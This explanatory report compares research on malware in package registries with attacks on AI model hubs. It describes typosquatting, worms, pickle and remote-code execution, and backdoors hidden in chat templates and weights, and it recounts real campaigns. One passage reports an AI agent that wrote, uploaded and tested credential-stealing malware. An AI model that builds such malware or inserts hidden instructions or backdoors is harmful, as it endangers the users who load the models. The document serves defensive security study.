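# What research on package registry malware predicts about poisoned model repositories

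## What are package registries and model hubs, and where can an attacker put harmful content in each?

A package registry is a public service from which developers install reusable software by name. npm is the main registry for JavaScript, and PyPI, the Python Package Index, is the main one for Python. A model hub, such as Hugging Face, similarly offers trained AI models for download. Strangers can upload files to all of these services with little more than a free account, and other people run those files on their own machines. Attackers have exploited this on package registries for about a decade, and researchers have measured how the attackers work and how long their uploads stay available. Model hubs are newer and have been studied less, so the package findings are a natural source of predictions about poisoned models. How well those predictions apply depends on what each kind of upload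 contains and when its contents take effect.

### Size and ownership

npm has belonged to the code-hosting company GitHub since April 2020, when GitHub (2020) announced that it had completed the purchase. The security team Sandworm counted 3,342,873 packages on it for a series on the state of npm in 2023. PyPI belongs to a non-profit, the Python Software Foundation, which depends on donations, as the blog post *PyPI packages are increasing rapidly* points out. In late November 2026 PyPI listed 941,507 projects and about 1.14 million users on its front page. Developers created more than 130,000 new projects there in 2025 alone, according to the annual review by PyPI (2025).

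Hugging Face has grown faster. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) counted 752,269 models on it in July 2024. By September 2026 the total had passed 3 million, with 500,000 datasets and more than 18 million users, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). The number of models on a hub is not directly comparable with the number of projects on PyPI, because a hub usually lists each retrained or compressed variant of a model separately, whereas PyPI groups its roughly 10 million releases under projects.

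Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to keep it open to every model builder and every make of hardware. In late October, Stan (2026) relayed a Reuters account in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that the US Justice Department was asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI. The purchase has not closed, and on December 4 the companies were still aiming to close in the first half of 2027 if regulators agree, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

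### One package, from upload to installation

A package is a bundle of code with a metadata file that lists its name, version number and dependencies (the other packages it needs to work). Its maintainer, the person or team with the right to publish under that name, uploads each new version using a password or an access token. Neither npm nor PyPI has a person review the new version before others can install it.

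A developer then types a single command, such as "npm install" and the package's name. Other people's content first comes in through the dependency list. The installer fetches every package on the list, and everything those packages need in turn, so one command can bring in code from dozens of strangers. In 2026, an attacker used this route against axios, a very widely used JavaScript library. *npm's defaults are bad* (2026) describes how the attacker hijacked a maintainer's account and published two versions of axios that pulled in a second package, which contained a program for controlling the victim's computer remotely.

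An attacker can also put harmful code in a package's install scripts, which run automatically when the package is installed. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) lists three such scripts, which run before, during and after installation. npm also ran an implicit build step for packages with parts written in lower-level languages. For most of npm's history, it did all of this without requiring the developer's approval. Version 12 of the npm client, released in July 2026, by default runs a dependency's scripts only if the project explicitly allows them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). Python's installer, pip, also runs a project's own build code when it installs from source, but it only unpacks a pre-built "wheel".

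The package's ordinary code runs later, when the developer's program imports it, with all of that program's permissions. npm's new default does not prevent this. Finally, an attacker can put harmful code in an update. A lockfile records the exact versions a project uses, but *npm's defaults are bad* reports that "npm install" can rewrite the lockfile when it does not match the project's list of requirements, so a newer version may be installed without anyone having chosen it.

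### One model, from upload to first reply

A model repository is one model's page on a hub, in effect a folder of files. It typically has the parts below, though the last is optional.

| Part | What it does | What an attacker could put there |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers that determine how the model behaves | A hidden behaviour; in some file formats, also code |
| Configuration | Settings such as the model's size and architecture | A reference to Python code for the loader to run |
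| Tokenizer | Converts text into the numbered pieces (tokens) that the model processes, and back | Altered conversions, which change what the model reads or returns |
| Chat template | A small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads | Instructions the user never typed |
| Python code | Defines parts of the model that the standard software lacks | Any program at all |

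Most users load a model through a software library such as Hugging Face's transformers. One line of code names the repository, and the library downloads the files and reads the configuration to find out what sort of network to build. The library already has the code for standard designs, but a repository with a new design has to supply its own. Users allow a repository's Python code to run by turning on a setting called trust_remote_code. The library then imports the Python files while it loads the model, and they run with the same rights as any other program the user starts. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known open models of 2025, so the practice is not confined to obscure uploads.

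Few model repositories contain Python files that run when a model is loaded. Siddiq and colleagues found such code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. The shares were higher on two smaller hubs, at 3.20% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope. Practically every upload to a package registry is code, so most of the danger might seem to be absent from Hugging Face.

The weights file can also run code if it is in a format such as pickle, a Python file format long used to store weights. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) explain in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* that a pickle file consists of instructions for rebuilding an object, and one of those instructions can call a function of the file author's choosing. This can happen when the file is loaded, even if the user has not enabled a setting like trust_remote_code. Safetensors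 is a format that stores only weights and simple metadata, and it is designed so that it cannot run code. It does not store the model's architecture either, as Casey and colleagues note, so a model with an unusual design may still need separate Python files.

Once the library has built the network and loaded the weights, the user types a first message. The chat template wraps it in the markers the model requires and often adds a system message (standing instructions from whoever runs the model). The tokenizer converts the result into tokens, which the model uses its weights to turn into a reply. Two more pieces of a stranger's work, the template and the weights, therefore affect this message and every later one.

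People who run models on their own computers often download just one file in GGUF, a single-file format that holds the weights and metadata, including the chat template. The program that runs the model reads the template and applies it automatically. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) points out that an attacker can change the template with an ordinary file editor, without any training or access to the victim's systems.

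### Three kinds of harmful content

The first kind of harmful content is code that runs on the user's machine. On a hub, it can be in a pickle file or in a repository's Python files. It can do whatever the user's account is allowed to do, such as copy passwords or open a connection through which the attacker issues commands. Zhao and colleagues found browser password theft and remote control among the malicious uploads they detected on Hugging Face. As with a malicious package, the harm comes from running a program, so it can happen even if the model never produces a reply.

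Instructions inserted into the text the model reads work differently. *BadTemplate* (2026) writes the text that reaches the model as a chain of pieces:

x = b ⊕ r ⊕ s ⊕ m ⊕ e

Here ⊕ means "followed by", b and e are the markers that open and close the text, r is the marker for whose turn it is, m is the message, and s is any string the template's author chooses to add. The user sees only m, but the model also receives s. If r marks a system message, s appears to come from whoever operates the model. An attacker can therefore change the model's instructions without tampering with its weights or making the user's machine run code it would not otherwise run. Any harm comes through the model's replies or through software that acts on them.

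The third kind is behaviour stored in the weights. An attacker can train or edit a model to act normally until a particular word, topic or situation appears, and then do something its user would not want. This is usually called a behavioural backdoor, and the input or condition that activates it is the trigger. A backdoor does its damage through the model's output, as an inserted instruction does, but it leaves no sentence for a reviewer to read because billions of numbers jointly produce the behaviour.

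Only the first of the three has a close counterpart in ordinary packages. A package can also contain a hidden condition, such as code that stays idle until a certain date. Unlike a condition hidden in a model's weights, it is written in a programming language, so an analyst who finds the right line can see what it does.

The distinction also matters when a format is called safe. Zhao and colleagues rated 15 model formats for exposure to code injection and listed GGUF among those with no known weakness. Their rating covers only the first kind of content, malicious code. The same GGUF file carries a chat template, which can hold the second kind, and weights, which can hold the third, so a user who has ruled out malicious code still knows little about the other two.

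### Six predictions from package research

The registry studies are about packages, so their implications for model hubs are inferences. Each prediction below should hold only where the mechanism behind it also operates on hubs.

1. Most malicious uploads imitate trusted names. On registries the common form is typosquatting, which means publishing under a name that is easily mistaken for a trusted one. It works because users choose by name and anyone can register a new one, and both conditions hold on hubs. Hubs may even make imitation easier. One of the attack scenarios in Siddiq and colleagues' study is a copy of a harmless model with altered code, presented as an improved or compatible version, and honest users publish modified copies of popular models all the time.

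2. The harmful code runs at the first automatic opportunity. GitHub, in its 2026 account of recent attacks on npm, explains that attackers used install scripts to steal credentials because they did not want to wait for the package's own code to run. The nearest equivalent on a hub is the moment of loading, so malicious code should turn up mostly in pickle files and in Python files that the loader imports. npm's change of default in July 2026 will probably push package attackers towards code that runs on import. The prediction has no obvious application to a behavioural backdoor, which is built to wait.

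3. Compromised trusted publishers are rarer but reach far more users. In an account takeover the attacker publishes malicious versions of a trusted project with stolen credentials, and so inherits its audience. The malicious axios versions were available for only two to three hours, but axios has 83 million downloads a week. At that average rate, people download it between 1 and 1.5 million times in such a window, although projects held to an earlier version would have escaped. Popular models have large audiences and their owners have access tokens that can leak, so this mechanism seems to carry over whole, whichever kind of content the attacker adds.

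4. Scanners miss altered attacks, and false alarms limit review. Zhao and colleagues criticise the existing model scanners for looking mainly for particular libraries and function calls, which lets disguised attacks through and flags harmless files. The rarity of malicious uploads makes the second problem worse. Their own system found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000. At that rate, a scanner that wrongly flagged just one harmless model in a thousand would raise about 705 false alarms, nearly eight for every malicious model it could find. For code on hubs the prediction looks safe. For weights it may be too optimistic, since it presupposes a known pattern to search for.

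5. Removal depends on outside reports, and copies outlive it. A registry can delete its own copy of a file but not everyone else's. During one npm outbreak automatic mirroring carried infected packages into Maven Central, a registry for Java, according to the security company Xygeni. Hubs copy from one another too: Siddiq and colleagues attribute a jump of 3,863 repositories with custom code on OpenCSG in August 2024 to a new feature for mirroring models from elsewhere. Models also have a route that packages mostly lack, because people retrain and merge them, and a behaviour in the original weights could persist in a derived model that shares no file with it.

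6. Signatures show who published, not whether the content is safe. A signature is a cryptographic proof that a file is unchanged since a known identity signed it. It can expose a copy that someone altered on the way to the user. It is no help if the signer is malicious, or if an attacker has taken over the signer's account or build system. This reasoning does not depend on what the file contains, so it should apply to weights as much as to code. With weights the gap may be wider, since an honest publisher can sign a model without knowing that it contains a backdoor from someone else's training data.

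## How do attackers use package registries?

Since 2020, several research groups have studied collections of malicious packages to find out how the packages reached victims and when the harmful code ran. The first three predictions about model hubs are based on their counts: imitated names, code that runs early, and rarer but far-reaching takeovers of trusted publishers. All of these counts are limited because they include only packages that somebody caught.

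### Five studies of malicious packages

*Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) presents the first hand-checked collection of packages from real attacks. The researchers searched advisories, research blogs and the vulnerability database of the security company Snyk, and found 469 malicious packages. Registries delete such packages, so the researchers could recover the code of only 174, mostly from mirrors and archives. These date from November 2015 to November 2019 and come from npm, PyPI and RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language. Of the 174, 61% imitated the name of an existing package. The harmful routine started at installation in 56% of them, when a program used the package in 43%, and when someone ran the package's tests in 1%. The most common aim, at 55%, was to steal data such as login keys and access tokens.

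Duan, Alrawi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages*, searched for unreported malware in more than a million packages on the same three registries. Their pipeline compared names, authors and release dates with those of popular packages and known malware, searched the source code for suspicious operations, and ran each package in an isolated environment to record which files and network addresses it accessed. They then checked the suspicious packages by hand and reported 339 new malicious ones, of which the registries confirmed and removed 278. RubyGems had 291 of the 339 and npm only 41, although npm was more than six times as large. The team then added 312 packages reported by others and sorted all 651 by attack route, finding that typosquatting was the most common and account takeover the second most common.

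In *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?*, Zahan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) worked mainly from metadata. Of about 1.5 million npm packages in June 2021, 2.2% had an install script. Of 3,635 packages that npm had removed as malicious, 93.9% did. The attack is not necessarily in the install script, and the researchers could read the malicious commands in only 485 of these packages, but in 442 of those the commands were in an install script.

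Two studies of PyPI found that most of the malicious packages they examined attacked at installation, but the shares differed considerably. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem*, took package names from lists kept by Snyk and another security company, Sonatype, and recovered many of the files from mirrors. They sorted 846 malicious packages by when they attacked: 68.6% at installation, 19% at import, and 12.4% later, when a program called a particular function. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, ran a new detector called PyGuard on packages released on PyPI between March and June 2024. It found 219 malicious packages missing from the public databases, and PyPI confirmed all of them. Of these, 94.4% attacked at installation and 4.2% at import.

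### Why the install-time shares are probably too high

Detectors find the kinds of attack their designers thought to look for. Duan and colleagues' rules flagged any package with custom installation logic and any package whose name resembled a popular one, so their pipeline was bound to find install-time attacks and lookalike names more easily than other attacks. npm had already caught all 3,635 packages in Zahan and colleagues' sample. PyGuard's behavioural patterns come from known malware, and it cannot detect a payload in a non-Python file or in code that a package fetches from elsewhere.

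If detectors were ten times as likely to catch a package that attacks at installation as one that attacks later, PyGuard's 94.4% would correspond to a true share of about 63%, still a majority. The 68.6% in Guo and colleagues' 2023 study would fall to about 18%. The factor of ten is only an assumption, because nobody knows how many late-acting packages remain undiscovered.

Repeated uploads also distort the shares, because attackers often publish the same code under many names. A percentage of uploads therefore mostly reflects the habits of the attackers who upload most. Ohm and colleagues could link 157 of their 174 packages to at least one other, and a single campaign accounted for 36. Ladisa, Ponta and colleagues (2023), in *On the Feasibility of Cross-Language Detection of Malicious Packages*, found the same problem on a larger scale in a later edition of that collection, which held 2,071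 malicious JavaScript packages. They kept only the latest version of each package, then one package per campaign, then one from each group that looked identical on all the features they measured, which left 102.

Ruby packages had no install scripts for attackers to use, and every RubyGems package in Ohm and colleagues' collection ran its malicious code only when a program used it. Most malicious packages on PyPI, by contrast, acted during installation. This suggests that, whatever the exact percentages, attackers take the earliest opportunity a registry gives them.

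Attackers also seem to change methods when a registry blocks one. On September 23, 2026, infected versions of two packages from the software maker MemTensor appeared, one on npm and one on PyPI. According to Antipov's *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* (2026), a Russian-language report, the malware did not run during installation. The Python version started when a program imported the library, and the npm version started when the application using the plugin did, so blocking install scripts gave no protection. npm had begun blocking those scripts by default about two months earlier. One incident cannot show that the new default caused the change, but it is the kind of attack one would expect after such a default is introduced.

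### Getting people to install a new package

Broadly, an attacker can either publish a new package and get people to install it, or add malicious code to a package they already use. *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (Ladisa, Plate and colleagues, 2022) gives the most complete account of the possible attacks, covering every stage from the first code contribution to the distribution of the finished package. The taxonomy, which 17 experts and 134 developers assessed, has 117 attack vectors and 33 safeguards, according to *Journey to the Center of Software Supply Chain Attacks* (Martinez, 2023).

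Typosquatting is the usual way to do the first. In Ohm and colleagues' collection, the median fake name was one character away from the real one, often because the attacker had dropped a letter or added a hyphen. Names containing "color" were a favourite target, since many people write "colour". Such packages take little work to make. Guo and colleagues found in 2023 that malicious packages on PyPI had about two Python files on average, and that in 43% of package files, more than 90% of the code was malicious. Most of these attackers had not copied the useful functions of the package they were imitating.

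Dependency confusion exploits the names of companies' internal packages and does not depend on a typing mistake. Many companies keep these packages on a private server, under names that do not exist on the public registry. If an attacker learns one of those names and registers it publicly, the company's installer may fetch the public package instead of the internal one. The researcher Alex Birsan disclosed the problem in 2021, as Churilov (2026) recounts in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*. None of the five studies reports a separate share for dependency confusion, so it is hard to say how common it is.

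Language models give attackers more names to register. A model that writes code sometimes tells the developer to install a package that does not exist, and an attacker can then register that name, which is called slopsquatting. Churilov put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package references in their answers were to packages that did not exist on the live registries. The models invented 2,282 different names in total, including 104 that all five produced. Of those 104, 54 were one character away from the name of a real package, so slopsquatting and typosquatting partly use the same names.

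About six months later, somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, or 1.1%. One of the 25 carried malware, one was an open name reservation and one was an empty package. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22, so the number of actual attacks could be anywhere from one to 23. The list of 104 shared names had also become public by accident, but attackers apparently did not use it. One of the 104 was registered, about the same rate as for the unpublished names, though a sample this small could have revealed only a rise to roughly 10% or more. For now this looks like a real but minor route, although trying it takes an attacker almost no effort.

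### Taking over a package people already use

Some attackers gain control of a package by offering to maintain it. In 2018 the developer of event-stream, an npm package, handed it to a stranger who had made such an offer. At the time, event-stream had 1.5 million downloads a week and about 1,600 other packages used it. Ohm and colleagues report that the new maintainer's malicious code was in a second package, encrypted so that it would run only inside one particular application, where it checked the balance of a cryptocurrency wallet. Attackers could offer to take over many other packages. Zahan and colleagues found that 58.7% of npm packages had gone two years without a change, and that 44.3% of maintainers had not updated any of their packages in that time.

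Attackers can also take over a maintainer's account by stealing or guessing the password, or by finding an access token that somebody left exposed. Zahan and colleagues found a less obvious weakness in npm, where 2,818 maintainers had email addresses on domains that had expired and were for sale. Anyone who bought one of these domains could receive the maintainer's password-reset messages and take over the account, unless it had a second login step. Those maintainers controlled 8,494 packages. The researchers reported the problem to npm.

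Duan and colleagues noticed that some hijackers published malicious code as an update to an old version of a package, even though fewer people use old versions. The researchers suspect the hijackers wanted to stay hidden for longer, since people on old versions may pay less attention to security.

An attacker can also interfere with the build pipeline, the automated process that turns source code into a finished package and publishes it. The best-known case, the compromise of the network-monitoring company SolarWinds, did not involve a package registry. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the attackers inserted a backdoor during the build, so the source code looked clean and the update carried the company's own valid signature. About 18,000 customers installed the update. In the attack on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools used on Linux, the attackers manipulated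 the project's maintainers and then hid their code with small changes to the build scripts, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026).

The September 2026 attack on MemTensor also went through the pipeline. Antipov reports that someone changed the company's automated release process, adding code that intercepted its npm and PyPI publishing tokens just before each release. It is still unclear how the attacker gained permission to change that process.

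### Why dependencies multiply reach

Most people who install a popular package do so because something else they chose depends on it. Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues studied these dependencies across npm in *Small World with High Risks* (2019) and concluded that malicious code in a single package may affect thousands of others. An attacker who compromises one maintainer's account can do damage on a similar scale, because active maintainers often control many packages.

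Duan and colleagues examined the 10,000 most downloaded packages on each of their three registries. Four-fifths of these listed no more than two dependencies, but had as many as 20 once indirect dependencies were included. The most extreme case had over 1,000. A developer who checks the two listed packages has therefore checked only a small part of what gets installed.

The number that matters to an attacker is how many packages depend on the target. The hijacked npm package eslint-scope had 15,356 dependents, counting indirect ones, and event-stream had 3,905. Duan and colleagues estimated that the four most popular compromised packages in their data had 776 million downloads in total, or 3.46 billion including downloads of their dependents.

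The second figure probably overstates how many people were exposed. Installing a dependent normally downloads the package too, so many installations must be counted more than once. Both figures also include harmless versions and downloads by automated build systems. Some packages reach a very large audience through their dependents, but the 4.5-fold difference between the totals does not mean there were 4.5 times as many victims.

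### Worms that spread with stolen publishing tokens

A worm is malware that copies itself to new victims without further help from its author. Registries are a good environment for one because many of the people who install packages also publish them, and the tokens they use for publishing are often on the same machine. Trent (2026), in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, and ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?* describe essentially the same cycle:

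1. A developer or an automated build system installs an infected package, and the malware runs.
2. It searches the machine for passwords and tokens, including those for publishing on npm.
3. It checks with the registry which of the stolen tokens work.
4. It downloads packages that the victim is allowed to publish, adds a copy of itself to each, raises the version number and publishes the result as a normal update.
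5. Other people install the updates, and the cycle starts again on their machines.

The attacker needs to compromise only the first account. After that, each infected maintainer's packages spread the malware to other maintainers who depend on those packages.

The best-known worms of this type are called Shai-Hulud. The first appeared on npm in September 2025, and a larger second version followed in November. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a count by the monitoring company Datadog of 796 infected packages, which together had more than 20 million downloads a week. The second version sent stolen data to public GitHub repositories that the attackers had created, so there was no central server for defenders to shut down. It was programmed to destroy the files in the user's home directory if it could neither spread nor send out any data, although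 there is no evidence that this happened on every infected machine.

The May 2026 wave stood out mainly for its speed. According to ITPro, attackers used one compromised maintainer account to publish 639 malicious versions of packages in the @antv family of charting libraries within an hour. Defenders stopped the wave quickly, but the same payload turned up in four other npm packages that September. Other attackers have since used the method, including those behind the ChainDrop worm of August 2026, which infected packages with more than two billion monthly installs (Muncaster, 2026, *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*).

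The MemTensor malware had code to spread in the same way on npm and PyPI at once, though Antipov reports no sign that it got beyond the company's own two packages. It was written to steal login details for Hugging Face, among other things. An infected package could therefore let an attacker change somebody's models, depending on the permissions attached to those details.

### Uploads compared with users reached

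The routes differ greatly in how often attackers use them and how many people each attack can reach. No study measured both for every route, so the figures below come from different years and registries and are only roughly comparable.

| Route | Evidence on frequency | Evidence on reach |
|---|---|---|
| Typosquatting | 61% of Ohm and colleagues' packages; the most common route among Duan and colleagues' 651 | 39,420 downloads in three months for PyGuard's 219 packages, most of them typosquats |
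| Dependency confusion | No separate count | No measurement |
| Names invented by models | 25 of 2,282 names registered in about six months, at least one with malware | No measurement |
| Adoption of an existing project | A small share of Duan and colleagues' 651 | 1.5 million downloads a week for event-stream |
| Account takeover | Second most common among Duan and colleagues' 651 | Over 20 million downloads a week for the 796 packages in the second Shai-Hulud wave |
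| Build-pipeline compromise | A few well-known cases | About 18,000 SolarWinds customers |

The difference in reach is very large. PyGuard's 219 packages had about 180 downloads each over three months, and some of those probably came from mirrors and security scanners. The packages in the second Shai-Hulud wave normally had about 119,000 downloads an hour in total, three times as many as the 219 packages had in all three months. The comparison is imperfect because the worm did not infect all its packages at once and many users would have stayed on older, clean versions, but only a very large correction would reverse the result. The axios hijack earlier in 2026 supports the same conclusion.

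A malicious package with many downloads can have few victims. Millions of people downloaded event-stream, but its hidden code targeted users of a single application. A typosquat with 100 downloads that steals every password it finds could harm more people than a narrowly aimed attack on a popular package.

The evidence for the first prediction is reasonably good. Lookalike names were the most common route in both studies that ranked the routes, and Guo and colleagues found that they were still the majority in 2024. But detectors look for such names, and campaigns inflate the count, so the true share could well be lower than 61%.

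The third prediction, that account takeovers are rarer, needs a correction because a worm can turn one takeover into many malicious uploads. The second Shai-Hulud wave infected more packages than Duan and colleagues had in their collection, and the May 2026 wave produced 639 malicious versions from one account. Takeovers are probably still rare as a share of initial break-ins, but no longer as a share of malicious uploads. Comparisons with model hubs need both counts, because a single worm could otherwise make takeover look like the usual method of attack.

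## Do attacks on model hubs follow the same patterns?

Attacks on model hubs resemble attacks on package registries in two ways. Most recent campaigns imitated a well-known model, and most of the malicious code ran as soon as somebody loaded the files. But none of the scans and incident reports described below includes a worm or the takeover of a popular publisher, while packages have suffered several worms and many takeovers. The evidence for models is also much thinner than for packages, consisting mainly of one large academic scan from 2024 and a series of incident reports since then.

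### MalHug, the first large scan

Zhao and colleagues built their scanner, MalHug, with the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, which keeps its own mirror of Hugging Face. They left out models with restricted access and scanned the remaining 705,991, along with 176,386 datasets, about 179 terabytes in all. The datasets mattered because 6,578 of them came with a loading script, a Python program that ran by default when someone loaded the dataset.

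MalHug first extracted anything that might run: loading scripts, the code inside pickle files, and custom layers in models made with Keras, a machine-learning library whose "Lambda" layers can hold arbitrary Python. It translated pickle instructions back into readable code without executing them. It then kept the code that used risky functions, such as those that run system commands or open network connections, and traced how data moved through it. A program that reads a machine's secrets and sends them out is far more suspicious than one that only reads secrets or only sends data. Finally, MalHug applied pattern rules to catch what the tracing would miss, such as malicious shell commands, and experienced researchers reviewed the results by hand.

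The tracing was necessary because risky functions are common in harmless code. The first filter found 4,639 uses of them, and 91.2% were of getattr, an everyday Python function. The researchers found no malicious use of getattr.

The final count was 91 malicious models, about one in 7,800, and 9 malicious dataset scripts, about one in 19,600. Of the models, 76 used pickle or a related format and 15 used Keras layers. One dataset script stole passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser. A model called baller10 opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's machine.

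There were fewer than 91 real attacks, because some of the uploads were researchers' experiments that did no direct harm. The two are sometimes hard to tell apart. The account behind baller10 published ten malicious models labelled "for research use", with warnings against downloading them, but the models still connected to outside servers. Casey and colleagues found a similar mixture in their 2024 study. Of 14 malicious model files, nine contained the same code for opening an outside connection, while others did things like list files or open a web browser. As with packages, one person's repeated uploads can make up much of a small count.

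MalHug's results are now mainly of historical interest. The uploads it caught date from March 2022 to June 2024, and Hugging Face has more than four times as many models today. MalHug also did not examine the Python files that a model repository can supply for use with trust_remote_code, and attackers used those files heavily in 2026.

### The fake Qwen2 models

The largest such campaign reported so far began in September 2026. Antipov (2026) describes, in the Russian-language article *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, how the company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven Hugging Face accounts. The repositories were disguised as small test versions of Qwen2, a family of open models from Alibaba. The attackers targeted owners of GPU servers who run models through Xinference and GPUStack, two programs for serving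 models to users. A tiny test model is a sensible disguise for these targets because an engineer may load one just to check that a new server works.

If the user had turned on trust_remote_code, the repository's Python code ran before the library loaded any weights, so the attacker did not need a software flaw. The most popular repository, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained no real model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner, which used the victim's hardware to earn money for the attacker. The script disguised the miner as a Linux system process, restarted it whenever it stopped and removed any rival miners. Some versions also opened a reverse shell.

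Hugging Face's automatic scanners, from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog, did not flag the repository. They checked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and did not detect what the Python code was doing. Pluto Security found the first wave only because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account.

After complaints, Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the accounts involved. A few days later, 19 more repositories appeared. The attacker then published a version that could break out of a container, the isolated environment in which many servers run programs, and take over the host machine. By the end of October, Hugging Face had blocked the main repository, but a copy under another account was still available.

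The 31 repositories had more than 32,000 downloads in total, of which qwen2-tiny accounted for 28,412. The other 30 averaged roughly 120 each, not far from the average of about 180 for PyGuard's malicious PyPI packages over three months. Most malicious uploads seem to get very few downloads on both kinds of service.

Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. It also saw nine machines, probably in one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed. Comments in simplified Chinese, servers rented from Alibaba Cloud and the hours of activity suggest a Chinese-speaking operator, but nobody has identified the person.

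A cruder version of the same disguise appeared in March. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository whose configuration file identified the model as Qwen2, but whose weights file was a 10-kilobyte pickle, about 30,000 times too small. Loading the pickle opened a reverse shell. The repository had 108 downloads in the three days before its discovery, and no scanner on Hugging Face had flagged it. It may have been a test, since the account was called LQCTestingSpace.

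### A credential stealer built by an AI agent

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an investigation by JFrog. On November 24, 2026, a new account published a repository named llama-3.2-1b-tuned, which sounds like a retrained version of one of Meta's Llama models. The repository's files contained a program that steals credentials.

Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine that had created it and posted that machine's secrets to Hugging Face, including an OpenAI key, a database password and a list of tasks. From these, JFrog concluded with high confidence that the malware was written by ARTEX, an AI agent for offensive hacking, which in this case ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The agent had uploaded the malware and then tested it on its own machine. JFrog could not identify the person directing it.

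The repository contained three means of running malicious code. Its configuration file pointed the loading software to malicious Python files, which would run for anyone who had enabled trust_remote_code. Two pickle files contained the same program. The chat template contained code designed to escape the restricted environment in which the transformers library processes templates. By default, PyTorch, the library that normally loads such pickle files, has blocked the pickle attack since version 2.6, and the restrictions in transformers stop the template code from escaping. Some other serving programs process templates without those restrictions.

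On a victim's machine, the program would have collected passwords and access keys from the system's settings, along with details of the hardware. It would then have used a write token included in the malware to save this data as a new file in the attacker's Hugging Face repository, instead of sending it to the attacker's own server. This makes the theft harder to spot, because a machine that runs models may contact Hugging Face for ordinary reasons.

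Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a fake Mistral model. It had no weights file, so there was no pickle for a scanner to find, and Hugging Face showed no warning. This version searched for files and settings that suggest it targeted a particular model-serving platform.

Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Counting this as 13 attacks would exaggerate it several times over, because only two of the repositories posed as useful models. Nine were malformed test repositories, apparently for probing how software loads tokenizers, and the names of the last two, "loot" and "lootrepo", suggest they were for stolen data.

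### Imitation when names have two parts

On PyPI a package has a single name, so an imitator must misspell it or add to it. Hugging Face names have two parts, the account and the model, so anyone can reuse the exact name of a famous model under a different account. *TypoSmart* (2025), a study of typosquatting across several registries, gives the example of qooqle-bert/bert-base-uncased, in which only the account name is wrong.

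HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a similar attack from May 2026, in which a repository took the name of OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied its description almost word for word. The main change to the description was an instruction to download the repository and run one of two files. On Windows, running the file installed a program that stole browser passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The repository became the top trending one on Hugging Face within 18 hours. Two weeks earlier, another account had uploaded six repositories with nearly identical malicious code, under names borrowed from DeepSeek, Qwen and other popular model families. HiddenLayer also found that the attackers shared infrastructure with a typosquatting campaign on npm, so the same group may have been behind both.

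In work presented in June 2025, researchers compared 1,020,755 models on Hugging Face with the 100 most downloaded ones and identified 1,574 potentially malicious imitations with lookalike names. Only 10.4% of these, or about 164 models, had suspicious or harmful characteristics, and many of the rest could be honest variants. The team also found 302 lookalike names among 127,011 organisations, with clear malicious intent in 4.8% of the 302, or about 14.

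Organisation names may deserve more attention than those small numbers suggest. *Practicalities of Malicious Models* (2024), whose author used malicious models in authorised security tests, argues that random harmful files on a huge hub are a minor concern because nobody will run them. The test attacks worked because the author registered an organisation name that engineers mistook for a real company's. This resembles dependency confusion more than attacks that rely on misspelled names, since the attacker claims a name that people already associate with someone else.

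### Taking over abandoned names

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, showed in 2025 that an attacker can sometimes take over a legitimate model's exact name. When a user or organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, the account name becomes available again. Anyone can then register it, recreate a model under its old name and wait for software that still downloads the model by that name.

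If the original owner deleted the account without transferring the model, requests for it fail until the attacker recreates it, so users may notice. A transfer is more dangerous. If a company buys another, moves its models to a new account and deletes the old one, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old names to the new location, so existing code keeps working and nobody has a reason to update it. If an attacker then registers the old account name and recreates a model there, the redirect stops and users receive the attacker's version.

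Unit 42 tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud platforms that offer models from Hugging Face. On each, the researchers found models whose original owners had gone, registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell. When they deployed the model through the platform, they gained access to the environment running it. On Google's platform, that environment was a container with limited permissions. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models whose names could be registered again.

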